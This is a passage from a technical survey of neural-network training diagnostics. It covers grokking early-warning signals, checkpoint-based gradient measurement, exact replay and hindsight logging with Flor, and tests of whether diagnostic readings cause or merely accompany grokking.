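The gap of 0.73 is large, but the two groups also differ in their mix of network widths. The grokking group covers the six chosen widths, while the other group includes every failed run across all available widths. D is a slope across network sizes, so a different mix of sizes can change it. A fairer comparison would use the same widths in both groups, with similar numbers of runs at each width.

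The value of 1.02 means that D in the grokking runs was already very close to 1 long before they grokked, at least when the networks are compared at the same epoch. But when the runs are aligned to grokking, the average before the transition was 1.12.

Alignment alone can create such a difference. Suppose a network with 10,000 parameters groks at epoch 400 and one with 100,000 parameters groks at epoch 200, and both have 0.30 events per parameter at epoch 100 and 0.24 at epoch 200. At either epoch, D is exactly 1. But t = −0.5 corresponds to epoch 200 for the small network and epoch 100 for the large one. Their avalanche sizes at that aligned time are 2,400 and 30,000, a ratio of 12.5, which gives a D of 1.10. These numbers are invented, and the actual effect depends on how the time to grokking varies with size. Plotting the whole crossing in both epochs and aligned time would show how much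 of it comes from the alignment.

Whether something happens exactly at grokking also depends on which event marks the transition. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, trained 30 networks on addition modulo 97. The total squared size of the weights varied most between runs at epoch 118, while average test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145. Measured from epoch 145, this peak in variation is at t = −0.19.

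### Why D can't give a warning during one run

A single training run has only one network size, so it gives only one point on the plot of log s against log N, which is not enough to fit a slope. Calculating D requires training several networks of different sizes and combining their avalanches. Aligned D also requires g, which is unknown until each network has grokked.

With ordinary epochs, a researcher no longer needs g but still needs several sizes. Wang's early-warning comparison also sorts the runs by whether they eventually grokked, which a researcher would not know at epoch 100 of a new experiment. The researcher could calculate D for all the runs together, but if only some will grok, the result describes a mixture. Avalanche size can still be recorded during a single run, with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, but whether it predicts grokking is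 a separate question from whether D does.

The XOR paper reports another signal that doesn't have this limitation, the Gini coefficient of the weights' absolute values. It is 0 when all the values are equal and approaches 1 when a few are far larger than the rest. It rose temporarily by about 25% around grokking, and computing it requires only the parameters of one network.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, test an early warning of grokking in single runs. Their method tracks the probabilities a network assigns to the correct answers for 100 fixed training examples. It fits a simple model to short stretches of training and raises an alarm if the model's error is more than ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive stretches. On 17 new runs, the method raised alarms in four of the five that grokked, with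 a median lead of 1,068 steps. It also raised alarms in six of the 12 that did not, so most of its alarms were false. On another set of seeds, the same rule detected none of the runs that grokked.

Despite these weaknesses, the method has a measured false-alarm rate. The gap between 1.02 and 1.75 doesn't provide one, because it compares two groups rather than individual runs.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) describes another kind of reading from one run, which uses values from the forward pass to measure how similar the attention patterns of a network's heads are. In modular addition, the average similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 near grokking and fell to 0.88 afterwards. Taking this and a related reading every ten steps added about 3% to training time. These readings describe what happens around grokking, but a rise in similarity would need the same kind of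 false-alarm test before anyone used it as a warning.

### Later studies

The follow-up by Wang and Du is the most direct test of whether the crossing appears outside small tasks. In Pico-LM, they measured D across four sets of gradients ranging from 0.59 million to 151 million entries. In Pythia, they used differences between saved parameters instead of gradients. Over the main part of training, D averaged 0.988 in Pico-LM and 0.996 in Pythia, and neither family had a sharp crossing like those in the grokking experiments. Across Pico-LM's 256-fold range of sizes, a D of 0.988 means the number of events per parameter fell by only about 6%.

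D also had no significant correlation with how strongly performance depended on model size (about −0.10 over 125 checkpoints in Pico-LM and −0.11 over 21 in Pythia). D hardly changed, so there was little variation to correlate with. Wang and Du therefore treat D as a stable background quantity in language models and look for differences in how long avalanches last. These language models had no sudden transition comparable to grokking, so this doesn't contradict the grokking results, but it limits what monitoring D could reveal in a large training run.

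In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also test whether grokking is a phase transition, but they vary the modulus instead of the number of parameters and track a property of the network's internal representations. Their data favour a transition over a smooth change, though they could not determine its type. This supports the general idea that grokking can behave like a phase transition, but it doesn't test D or the avalanche procedure.

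In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) measured the effective rank of a network's embedding, roughly the number of directions it uses. Two networks with slightly different limits on their weights had similar ranks at grokking, about 46 and 48. After much longer training, the first network's rank was still about 42, while the second's had fallen to about 12. Other readings taken near grokking, including D, might likewise describe a passing stage rather than the finished network.

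No one appears to have independently replicated the shadow comparison so far. Truong, Verma, and Chen and colleagues cite Wang's work on grokking only as related research. Wang offers the gradient snapshots, saved networks and analysis scripts on request. If the snapshots include the shadow runs, another group could, without retraining any networks, recalculate D and check whether the shadow curve crosses 1.

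## Measurement on saved checkpoints and frozen copies

Wang and Du computed their language-model measurements from saved data, so the measurements could not have disturbed training. A researcher can do the same with most diagnostics by saving checkpoints during a run and measuring them later, or by measuring a frozen copy, a duplicate of the network whose parameters stay fixed. Either method removes most of the ways a diagnostic can interfere with training. But the measured gradient may differ from the one that training used, and checkpoints alone don't record what happened between them.

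### Measuring after the run

Gao and colleagues measured saved copies of their object-position network to find out whether the gradients from different object categories pointed in different directions on the shared parameters. The gradient of a batch that mixes categories can't show this, because averaging hides the differences.

They therefore computed new gradients after training:

1. Save a checkpoint after every epoch.
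2. Pick a random subset of the training data and use it for every checkpoint.
3. Load each checkpoint and go through the subset once, with the same batch size and data order, computing gradients without updating any parameters.
4. Average the gradients within each category and compute the cosines between categories.

Gao and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every checkpoint so that the learning-rate schedule would not affect the gradients. This precaution should make no difference, because the learning rate only affects updates and the procedure doesn't update the model.

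All five premises of the induction hold for the finished run, because the diagnostic is a separate program that runs later. It can't write to the training gradients, draw from the training run's random generators, leave the network in the wrong mode or change the compiled training code. Saving checkpoints during training still takes time and memory, so a paired test of the whole procedure should include a run that saves none.

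Because every checkpoint uses the same subset, a change in the cosines can't come from a change of examples. But an unrepresentative subset may bias every reading in a similar way, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact values.

### Pausing a live run

In *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) paused training between optimizer steps to measure the networks. They studied fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing network further on a new task. Accuracy on the training examples often keeps rising after accuracy on held-out examples has levelled off. They attribute this to the network increasingly fitting details that only a few examples share, so the gradients of different examples concentrate on different parameters.

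The measurement in language models used 128 fixed training examples and the parameters of certain layers near the output. For each example, the absolute value of each gradient entry is divided by the sum of the absolute values, so a gradient of (3, −1) becomes (0.75, 0.25), and (1, 3) becomes (0.25, 0.75). The reading is the average squared distance of these lists from their mean. For these two gradients, the mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the reading is 0.125. If the two examples had the same gradient, the reading would be 0.

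At each measurement, the program switches the network to testing mode. For each example, it clears the stored gradients, runs the network on that example alone and computes its gradient. It then clears the gradients again and returns to training mode without making an update. These steps protect different parts of the training state:

| Step | What it protects |
|---|---|
| Clearing the gradients after each example | The gradient used in the next update |
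| Making no update | The parameters and the optimizer's memory |
| Using testing mode for the measurement | The running means in batch normalization |
| Restoring training mode | The network's behaviour in later steps |

Pausing only between optimizer steps also ensures that clearing the gradients doesn't discard a partial sum needed for the next update.

The procedure protects the random generators less well. Li and colleagues set dropout to 0 in all their experiments, so the measurement had no dropout masks to disturb. But the program also evaluates training and validation accuracy at the same points, and the forum cases showed that reading through a validation set can change the next shuffle. The published steps don't include saving and restoring the generators' states, which would be worth adding when reusing the procedure.

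The reading was positively correlated with the gap between training and validation accuracy in all 90 language runs. Both quantities tend to rise over time, which could produce such a correlation by itself. However, the correlation remained positive in 89 runs after Li and colleagues removed a linear time trend, and in 79 after they removed a logarithmic one.

### Fresh gradients and exact replay

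Gao and colleagues call their procedure a "replay pass", but it doesn't repeat any step of training. Like Li and colleagues, they compute a fresh gradient, meaning a new gradient on examples of their choice. An exact replay recreates a step that training actually took. In the notation used earlier, the two are

exact replay: g(t) = G(s(t), b(t))

fresh gradient: h(t) = G′(θ(t), c)

Here θ(t) is the saved parameters and buffers, c is the chosen set of examples, and G′ is the measuring program, which may use a different mode or precision from the training program G.

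Replaying the gradient of a single step requires the same parameters, buffers, batch, random-generator states, loss scale and arithmetic as the original step. The program computes the gradient before the optimizer runs, so the optimizer state is needed only to continue to the next step, which starts from the updated parameters.

Unlike a fresh gradient, an exact replay from one checkpoint can be checked against the next. If the replay's final state matches the saved one in every bit, the gradients along the way were almost certainly those that training used. Exact replay requires the deterministic settings described for paired runs.

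Exact replay also reproduces most faults in the training program. If that program failed to clear old gradients, the replay will too, and a diagnostic can record the combined gradient. A separate measuring program would probably clear them, which would hide the fault. It would also miss the clipping error in BLOOM, because it never runs the optimizer. But for questions about the network itself, such as whether categories conflict, a fresh gradient is often more useful than the one used in training.

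### Hindsight logging

*Hindsight Logging for Model Training* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes Flor, a system that makes replay practical. The developer logs only the loss and accuracy during training, while Flor saves checkpoints. If the loss curve later looks odd, the developer adds a log statement to the training script, and Flor reruns only the parts needed to produce the missing values.

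Saving a checkpoint involves copying data from the GPU to main memory, converting it to bytes and writing it to disk. On average, converting the data took 4.3 times as long as writing it. Flor therefore starts a second process that converts and writes the data from its own frozen view of main memory while training continues. This cut the average overhead of checkpointing from 4.76% to 1.74%.

Flor also adjusts how often it saves. Its main rule is that total saving time must stay below a chosen fraction of total computing time:

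k × M < ε × n × C

Here M is the time to save one checkpoint, C is the time for one epoch, n is the number of epochs so far, k is the number of checkpoints including the next one, and ε is the limit, set to 6.67% in the tests. If an epoch takes 100 seconds and a checkpoint takes 20, Flor can save about once every three epochs. The rule matters most in fine-tuning, where epochs can be short and checkpoints large. Without the rule, checkpointing added 91% to the time of one fine-tuning job and 28% to another. None of the eight jobs tested exceeded the limit when Flor used the rule.

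How long a replay takes depends on where the developer puts the new log statement. If the statement is outside the loop over batches, for example in an evaluation at the end of each epoch, Flor can load the saved state and skip the batches. These replays were 7 to 1,123 times faster than retraining, partly because they used several GPUs.

Gradients exist only inside the loop over batches, so logging them means rerunning every batch in the chosen range. Flor can give different epochs to different GPUs, each starting from its own checkpoint. With 200 epochs and 16 GPUs, the busiest GPU replays 13 epochs, so the replay can be at most 200/13, or about 15.4, times faster. The replay still needs about as much total computation as the original run.

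Hindsight logging saves the most time when developers seldom need the extra data. In one image network, logging histograms of the weights, activations and gradients four times per epoch increased training time by 180%, or by 26% when a background process did the writing. A developer who always looks at the histograms may still prefer the 26% increase to running training again.

### Does the replay agree with the record?

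Flor analyses the training script to determine what to save, and it can miss part of the state, such as the learning-rate schedule. To replay epoch 25, it therefore starts the script from the beginning rather than jumping straight to that epoch. It loads the saved result of each earlier loop over batches instead of running the loop, and executes the quick statements in between. These include the step that advances the learning-rate schedule, so the schedule is correct when epoch 25 begins.

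After the replay, Flor compares the new log with the original and warns the developer of any differences other than those from the added statements. Garcia and colleagues argue that loss and accuracy are fairly unique to a training run. The comparison should catch large mistakes, such as a wrong learning rate or different batches. It is more likely to miss small ones, which can leave the loss looking normal, as happened in the disturbed language models. Comparing hashes of the full state at the next checkpoint would be a stricter test.

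The example script in *Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2023) checkpoints the model and optimizer and logs the original seed, but doesn't list the current states of the random number generators. Skipping a loop over batches also skips its random draws, so unless something else restores the generators, a replayed epoch could shuffle the data differently. The new log would then contain measurements of gradients that training never used. The log comparison would probably reveal this, because different batches usually give different losses.

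### Later versions of Flor

The 2023 paper introduces FlorDB, which extends replay to earlier versions of a project. FlorDB stores the code after every run. When a developer adds a log statement to the newest script, FlorDB finds the matching place in older scripts, inserts the statement and replays those runs. This worked in every case in the paper's main evaluation. A developer still has to check that the statement means the same thing in each version. For example, if an older script clipped gradients earlier in the step, the same statement could record clipped gradients in one run and unclipped ones in another.

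FlorDB estimates replay time in advance with an error of at most 5%, which is useful for gradients because they require the slowest type of replay. It can also save storage by keeping as few as two checkpoints per run, one from the middle and one from the end. Two machines can then replay the two halves at once, halving the wait. If replay is exact, even two checkpoints are enough to recover the gradient at every step, whereas computing fresh gradients at those checkpoints would give only two readings.

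*Flow with FlorDB* (Garcia, Chasins and colleagues, 2024) extends the system beyond training to the scripts that prepare data, run the trained model and collect corrections from people. The system records which code and data produced each result. These records can help with replay, because a training script may give different gradients if someone has changed the program that prepares its data since the original run.

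### What a fresh gradient can miss

Short events can fall between checkpoints. If a run saves its parameters every 1,000 steps and the gradient norm spikes for 20 steps at a random time, the chance that a checkpoint falls within the spike is 2%. Exact replay can recover a spike caused by the program, but probably not one caused by a temporary hardware fault. After such a fault, the replay's final state may not match the next checkpoint, which would reveal that something happened.

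A checkpoint with only the parameters also lacks the optimizer's memory. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis give a formula for how quickly an optimizer's running average forgets old gradients. The influence of a gradient halves after

log 0.5 / log β

steps, where β sets how slowly the average changes. With the common AdamW settings of 0.9 for the average gradient and 0.999 for the average square, this is about 7 and 693 steps. If a researcher restarts from saved parameters with empty averages, the updates can therefore differ from the original ones for many hundreds of steps. For their experiments on changing the gradients, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every branch from the same saved model, optimizer and data-stream state.

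In some training methods, the loss depends on data stored from earlier updates. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell examples apart, may compare each batch with a queue of representations from earlier batches. An entry stays in the queue for about K/B updates, where K is the queue length and B is the batch size. With 65,536 entries and batches of 256, that is 256 updates. Without the saved queue, a researcher can't reproduce the training loss or its gradient at the checkpoint.

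Data preparation can also change during training. Some programs crop or distort images more strongly as training goes on, so measuring every checkpoint on unaltered images leaves out part of what the network was learning from.

### Dropout, normalization and precision

Switching off dropout can change the gradient considerably. Suppose a network adds two signals, each equal to 1 and multiplied by a weight of 1, and the target is 1. The loss is half the squared error. In testing mode the output is 2, the error is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1). During training, dropout removes each signal with probability one half and doubles any that remain:

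| Signals kept | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | (6, 6) |
| First only | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Second only | 2 | (0, 2) |
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

The average of these four gradients is (2, 2). The testing-mode gradient is half the average training gradient, and it doesn't match any of the four individual gradients. Li and colleagues avoided this discrepancy by training without dropout.

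Their image networks had a similar problem with batch normalization, which uses different means in training and evaluation modes. Measuring in training mode would not have solved this, because they ran each example alone, without the rest of its original batch.

Measurements can also use a different numerical precision from training. In experiments on artificial data, the training forward pass used a 16-bit format called BF16 for some operations, while the measurements used 32 bits. BF16 rounds 1.003 to 1, so the measured gradients were more precise than those used in training. In a test of how much precision mattered, the average correlation between the reading and the accuracy gap stayed positive. A small rounding difference usually has little effect on a gradient norm or cosine at a single checkpoint, but it can grow and matter more during a long replay on another type of GPU.

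### Public checkpoint series

Many researchers use checkpoints that others have published, which limits what they can measure. Pythia, the family of language models that Wang and Du studied, has public checkpoints every 1,000 steps for most of training. Its developers also published the order of the training data, so a researcher can compute a checkpoint's gradient on the batch that training used next. The standard downloads contain the parameters but not the optimizer state, so a researcher cannot reproduce the next update from them alone.

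The differences between saved parameters that Wang and Du used for Pythia also miss movements that cancel out, because each difference is the sum of all the updates between two checkpoints. If a parameter rises by 0.5 over 500 steps and falls by 0.5 over the next 500, the difference over those 1,000 steps is zero. The saved gradients they used for Pico-LM avoid this cancellation between steps.

OPEN-1B, the replayable model from Donaghy and colleagues, comes much closer to meeting the requirements for exact replay because its developers save the full data position and its software doesn't depend on one type of processor.

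Storage is one reason to leave the full training state out of some published checkpoints. For a model with a billion parameters in 32-bit precision, 100 checkpoints take up 400 GB with the parameters alone and 1.2 TB with AdamW's two moving averages included. A developer could publish the parameters often and the full training state at a few points. Others could then compute new gradients at many checkpoints and, with the same software and data, rerun the parts of training that looked unusual.

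## Acting on a reading, and testing whether it shows a cause

A diagnostic can change training even if no code connects it to the update. If an alarming reading leads a researcher to lower the learning rate, or a scheduler (a program that manages training jobs) to stop the run automatically, the run depends on that reading. The induction proof doesn't cover such decisions, because it assumes that the training procedure is the same with and without the diagnostic.

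Choosing among the checkpoints of a finished run affects only which network gets published.

### Stopping a run or choosing from it

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared these two uses of a reading. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger one on two image datasets. Their criterion for judging checkpoints was a loss or a measure such as accuracy, computed on validation data. In one arrangement, every run continued to its planned end, and the criterion then picked a checkpoint. In the other, the criterion was also used to stop the run once its value had not improved for a set number of epochs, known as the patience.

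Suppose validation accuracy over six epochs is 70%, 74%, 73%, 74%, 73% and 78%. Choosing the best checkpoint after the full run gives the sixth. With a patience of three, the run stops after the fifth epoch because accuracy has not risen above 74% for three epochs. The program then keeps the second checkpoint and never produces the sixth.

Apicella and colleagues found no criterion for choosing a checkpoint that was best in every setting. When runs were completed, choosing by the measure used in the final test often worked as well as choosing by a loss, or better. With early stopping, the ranking of criteria changed in several settings, and choosing by the final test's measure could do worse. One possible reason is that accuracy often stays flat while the loss is still improving slightly, so the run reaches its limit on checks without improvement and stops. A diagnostic that ranks saved checkpoints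 well therefore needs a separate test before it is used to stop runs.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its head gradient

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, choose checkpoints by the gradient norm of the head, the last layer of a network, which turns its internal signals into a score for each class. For a batch of B examples, the head's gradient is

g = (1/B)(P − Y)Zᵀ

where P holds the predicted probabilities, Y has a 1 for each correct class and 0 elsewhere, and Z holds the signals entering the head. Take one example with signals (1, 2) and two possible classes. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the norm of g is 1.26. At a probability of 0.9 it is 0.32. The rule smooths the norm over time and picks the checkpoint near the end of training where it is smallest.

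The method needs labels for one batch but no separate validation set. The ordinary backward pass already computes the head's gradient, so a shadow diagnostic could use a copy of it.

In Wu and Summa's experiments on seven image networks, the chosen checkpoint was on average 4.24 percentage points less accurate than the best one available. Adjusting the settings for each network reduced this gap to 1.12 points, a figure they call optimistic. Choosing settings by the size of the gap requires the validation labels that the method is supposed to avoid. Wu and Summa describe all their experiments as illustrative, and their main results don't include the obvious comparison with keeping the last checkpoint.

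A small head gradient can also be a sign of memorisation. Just before grokking, for example, a network's head gradient on a training batch is small although its test accuracy is low. Whether a small head gradient is a good sign also depends on the task. Wu and Summa report that larger head gradients went with better images in a network that generates images.

### Timing a change to the optimizer

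Liu and colleagues used readings from one run to change the next. In an ordinary language-model run, they computed their sensitivity score, which estimates how strongly a checkpoint responds to a small disturbance, every 500 steps. They then trained the model again and damped the optimizer after the points with high scores. The strength of the damping, a, was the amount by which the score exceeded 0.70, and the learning rate was multiplied by

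1 / (1 + 0.35a)

with a lower limit of 0.8. At step 2,000 the score was 1.116, so a was 0.416 and the learning rate fell by about 13% for the next 500 steps. The damping also weakened AdamW's memory of past gradients, slowed changes in its average of squared gradients and limited the length of each update. It was active in four of the ten intervals.

Two further runs used the same amounts of damping, but in the intervals where the gradient norm or the update norm had been largest. Liu and colleagues then disturbed saved points from each run and trained for 200 more steps:

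| Timing of the damping | Distance between updates, average of ten checkpoints | Validation loss | Most likely tokens that differed, sensitive checkpoint | Generated texts that stayed identical, sensitive checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damping | 0.514 | 3.919 | 35.7% | 0.8% |
| Gradient norm | 0.244 | 4.028 | 0.76% | 80.5% |
| Update norm | 0.245 | 4.088 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sensitivity score | 0.227 | 4.030 | 0.83% | 88.3% |

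Damping made the model far less sensitive to disturbances, but it also raised validation loss by 0.11 nats (natural-log units), which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 10%. Each step also took 21% longer with the damping code.

The choice of signal mattered much less than the damping itself. Damping timed by the gradient norm reduced the distance 94% as much as damping timed by the sensitivity score, and it changed slightly fewer of the most likely tokens. The sensitivity score did better on generated texts, but the 7.8-point gap comes from only ten of 128 texts. Each schedule had only one training run, so differences this small might not appear with another seed.

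The gradient norm was only weakly related to the later separation in the ordinary run, so damping timed by it should have worked badly if good timing were essential. A run with the same damping at random times would test whether the damping has to be timed by a reading. Timing did affect the loss, which rose by about 0.06 more when the update norm set the timing than when either of the other signals did.

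The scores also describe the original run. Once damping begins at step 1,500, the new run passes through different states, so its sensitive periods may come at different steps.

### An alarm that lowers the learning rate

Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate during training when their grokking alarm went off, and compared this with halving it at step 4,000 or at a random step, with ten runs for each strategy. Using the alarm gave no reliable speedup, and one of its ten runs failed to grok, while all the runs with fixed or random timing succeeded.

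One failure in ten is too little evidence that acting on the alarm was harmful. The fixed-time runs are also a poor comparison, because their learning rate fell, on average, 773 steps after grokking, too late to prevent it in a typical run. A fairer test would give each control run the alarm time from a different run. The changes would then come at similar stages of training in both groups, but in the control group they would not depend on the run's own readings.

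### Spectral entropy as a warning

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, propose a warning signal for grokking and then test whether the measured quantity affects learning. The signal describes how evenly a network's internal signals vary in different directions. They take the signals just before the last layer for 512 fixed training examples, and find the share p of the total variance along each of d main directions. The normalised spectral entropy is

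H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d) / log d

H is 1 if the variance is the same in every direction and 0 if it all lies along one direction. If the variance is split equally between two of four directions, H is 0.5.

Ten networks learning addition modulo 97 grokked after an average of 14,360 steps. In all ten, H dropped markedly before grokking, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

The evidence for a fixed threshold is weaker. Truong and colleagues report that H always falls below about 0.609 before a network groks. But 0.609 is the average value of H at grokking, and individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. If H falls steadily, as they describe, a network that grokked at 0.654 did so before H reached the threshold.

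They also fit a formula that predicts when grokking will happen, and reported an error of 3–4%. But they measured that error one step before grokking, when predicting that it would happen immediately would have been almost perfectly accurate. They estimated the uncertainty for an individual run at about ±6,000 steps.

All ten networks grokked, so this experiment can't provide a false-alarm rate. An alarm based on H would have been wrong in another experiment, where H fell from 0.76 to 0.15 in a simpler type of network but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

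### Why a warning need not be a cause

A reading can change before every case of grokking and still have no influence on it. H might fall because the network is learning a useful way to represent the numbers, which might separately raise test accuracy. Truong and colleagues found that as H fell, the internal signals more closely matched wave patterns that can solve modular addition. The average correlation between H and this match was −0.82 before grokking. Both readings may describe the same process, and recording them more often would not show which change, if either, causes grokking. Testing that requires changing the quantity and seeing whether learning changes too.

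Truong and colleagues tried this by mixing the internal signals of different examples before computing the loss:

z′ᵢ = 0.9zᵢ + 0.1zⱼ

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the signals for two examples in the batch.

| Condition | Networks that grokked | Average step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixing, with weights rescaled to their ordinary size | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

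The paper reports delays of 5,020 steps for mixing alone (the averages in the table differ by 5,060) and 8,304 steps with rescaling. It concludes that the fall in H, rather than the growth of the weights, is the main driver. It does not make a fully causal claim, because mixing may have side effects, such as changing AdamW's running averages.

A more basic objection is that mixing doesn't directly change H. If the program pairs examples at random, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so each direction's share of the variance stays the same, and so does H. But mixing does change the loss that the network has to reduce, so it may slow learning in some other way, and H may fall later as a result.

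The control for weight size is also incomplete. Adding rescaling to mixing lengthened the delay by more than 3,000 steps, but no group had rescaling without mixing, so rescaling may itself slow grokking. Truong and colleagues also state that mixing keeps H from falling below 0.609, yet all ten mixed networks grokked. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network must cross the threshold to grok.

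### Restricting the gradient to a few directions

Gradients can be misleading about cause even when they consistently point in one direction. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) recounts a finding that late in training, gradients lie mostly along a few high-curvature directions, yet steps restricted to those directions often fail to lower the loss.

For example, at x = 1, y = 10, the loss 50x² + 0.5y² has gradient (100, 10), which points almost entirely along x. With a learning rate of 0.02, a step along x alone moves x from 1 to −1 and leaves the loss at 100. A step along y alone moves y from 10 to 9.8 and lowers the loss to about 98, so all of the decrease comes from the smaller gradient component.

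Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, tested a diagnostic of this kind on small transformers learning modular arithmetic. The diagnostic takes gradients of the attention parameters from 20 successive checkpoints and finds the three main directions among them. Moving the parameters along these directions changed a measure of the network's features far more than moving them in random directions. For addition, the ratio of the squared changes peaked at about 220 on average, so the changes themselves were about 15 times larger at the peak. Xu points out that a large effect is partly built in, because the gradient and the feature measure depend on the same derivatives.

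This result could suggest that the network has to move along the diagnosed directions in order to grok. Xu tested the idea by changing the attention gradients before AdamW received them:

| Attention gradient that AdamW received | Average step of grokking, three seeds |
|---|---|
| Full gradient | 3,358 |
| All but the three diagnosed directions | 3,300 |
| Only the three diagnosed directions | 1,525 |
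| All but three random directions | 3,358 |
| Only three random directions | 1,425 |

Keeping only the diagnosed directions made grokking 2.2 times faster, but keeping only random directions made it 2.36 times faster, and removing the diagnosed ones made almost no difference. The diagnostic identifies directions to which the features are sensitive, but this experiment gives no sign that they play a special role in causing grokking. Without the random control, the first result would have looked like strong evidence that they do.

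Xu concludes that any three directions are enough, but the random condition may have a different explanation. The attention layers have 131,072 parameters, so three random directions, newly chosen at every step, keep only about 0.5% of the gradient's length on average. AdamW then enlarges what remains, because it divides by the gradient's typical size. The attention layers therefore received updates that were barely related to the loss, and the network still grokked sooner. Perhaps ordinary attention updates slow grokking in this setting. Training with the attention layers frozen would help test that.

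Where a researcher intervenes in the training step can also create a false effect. In an earlier version, Xu removed the diagnosed directions from AdamW's finished update, and grokking on addition seemed to become 1.21 times faster. The speedup vanished when Xu removed them from the gradient instead. Xu attributes the apparent speedup to AdamW's running averages, which still contained information from the full gradient in the earlier version.

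Restricting gradients doesn't always help. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which suppressing the part of the gradient outside a learned set of directions prevented grokking, while increasing curvature had no effect. The paper's own method finds the directions in an ordinary run, then retrains from the same starting point. If the earlier experiments did the same, the results may differ because Xu's directions could change during training.

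### Safeguards

Once a reading becomes a training target, it is no longer independent evidence, because training can improve the reading without improving what it was meant to indicate.

Anyone who plans to act on a reading, or to have a scheduler act on it, should fix the rule before the run starts, including the threshold, how often to check it and what to do when it is crossed. On Wang and colleagues' 17 new runs, an alarm set off by a single reading above five times the run's baseline caught all five runs that grokked but also flagged 11 of the 12 that didn't. With a threshold of 20 times the baseline, it caught two of the five and flagged three of the 12. Someone who chose the threshold afterwards could therefore report either perfect detection or far fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues fixed their main rule beforehand and reported the alternatives alongside it.

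A log of interventions should record each reading that led to a decision, the action taken and the training step. It should also include decisions to leave a run alone. If the program saves the full training state before each action, someone can later resume from that state without the action and measure the difference.

Stopped runs belong in the log as well. Truong and colleagues suggest that a network is unlikely to grok if its entropy stops falling. If a team stops every such run, it will never find out whether any would have grokked later, so the rule will seem to have no exceptions.

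In some runs, the readings should be hidden from both staff and schedulers until training ends. Comparing these runs with ones whose readings are visible measures the effect of people's decisions. Hiding the readings also gives a fairer test of an alarm. If an alarm correctly predicts that training will fail, and an engineer prevents the failure by lowering the learning rate, the alarm will look false in the run's records.
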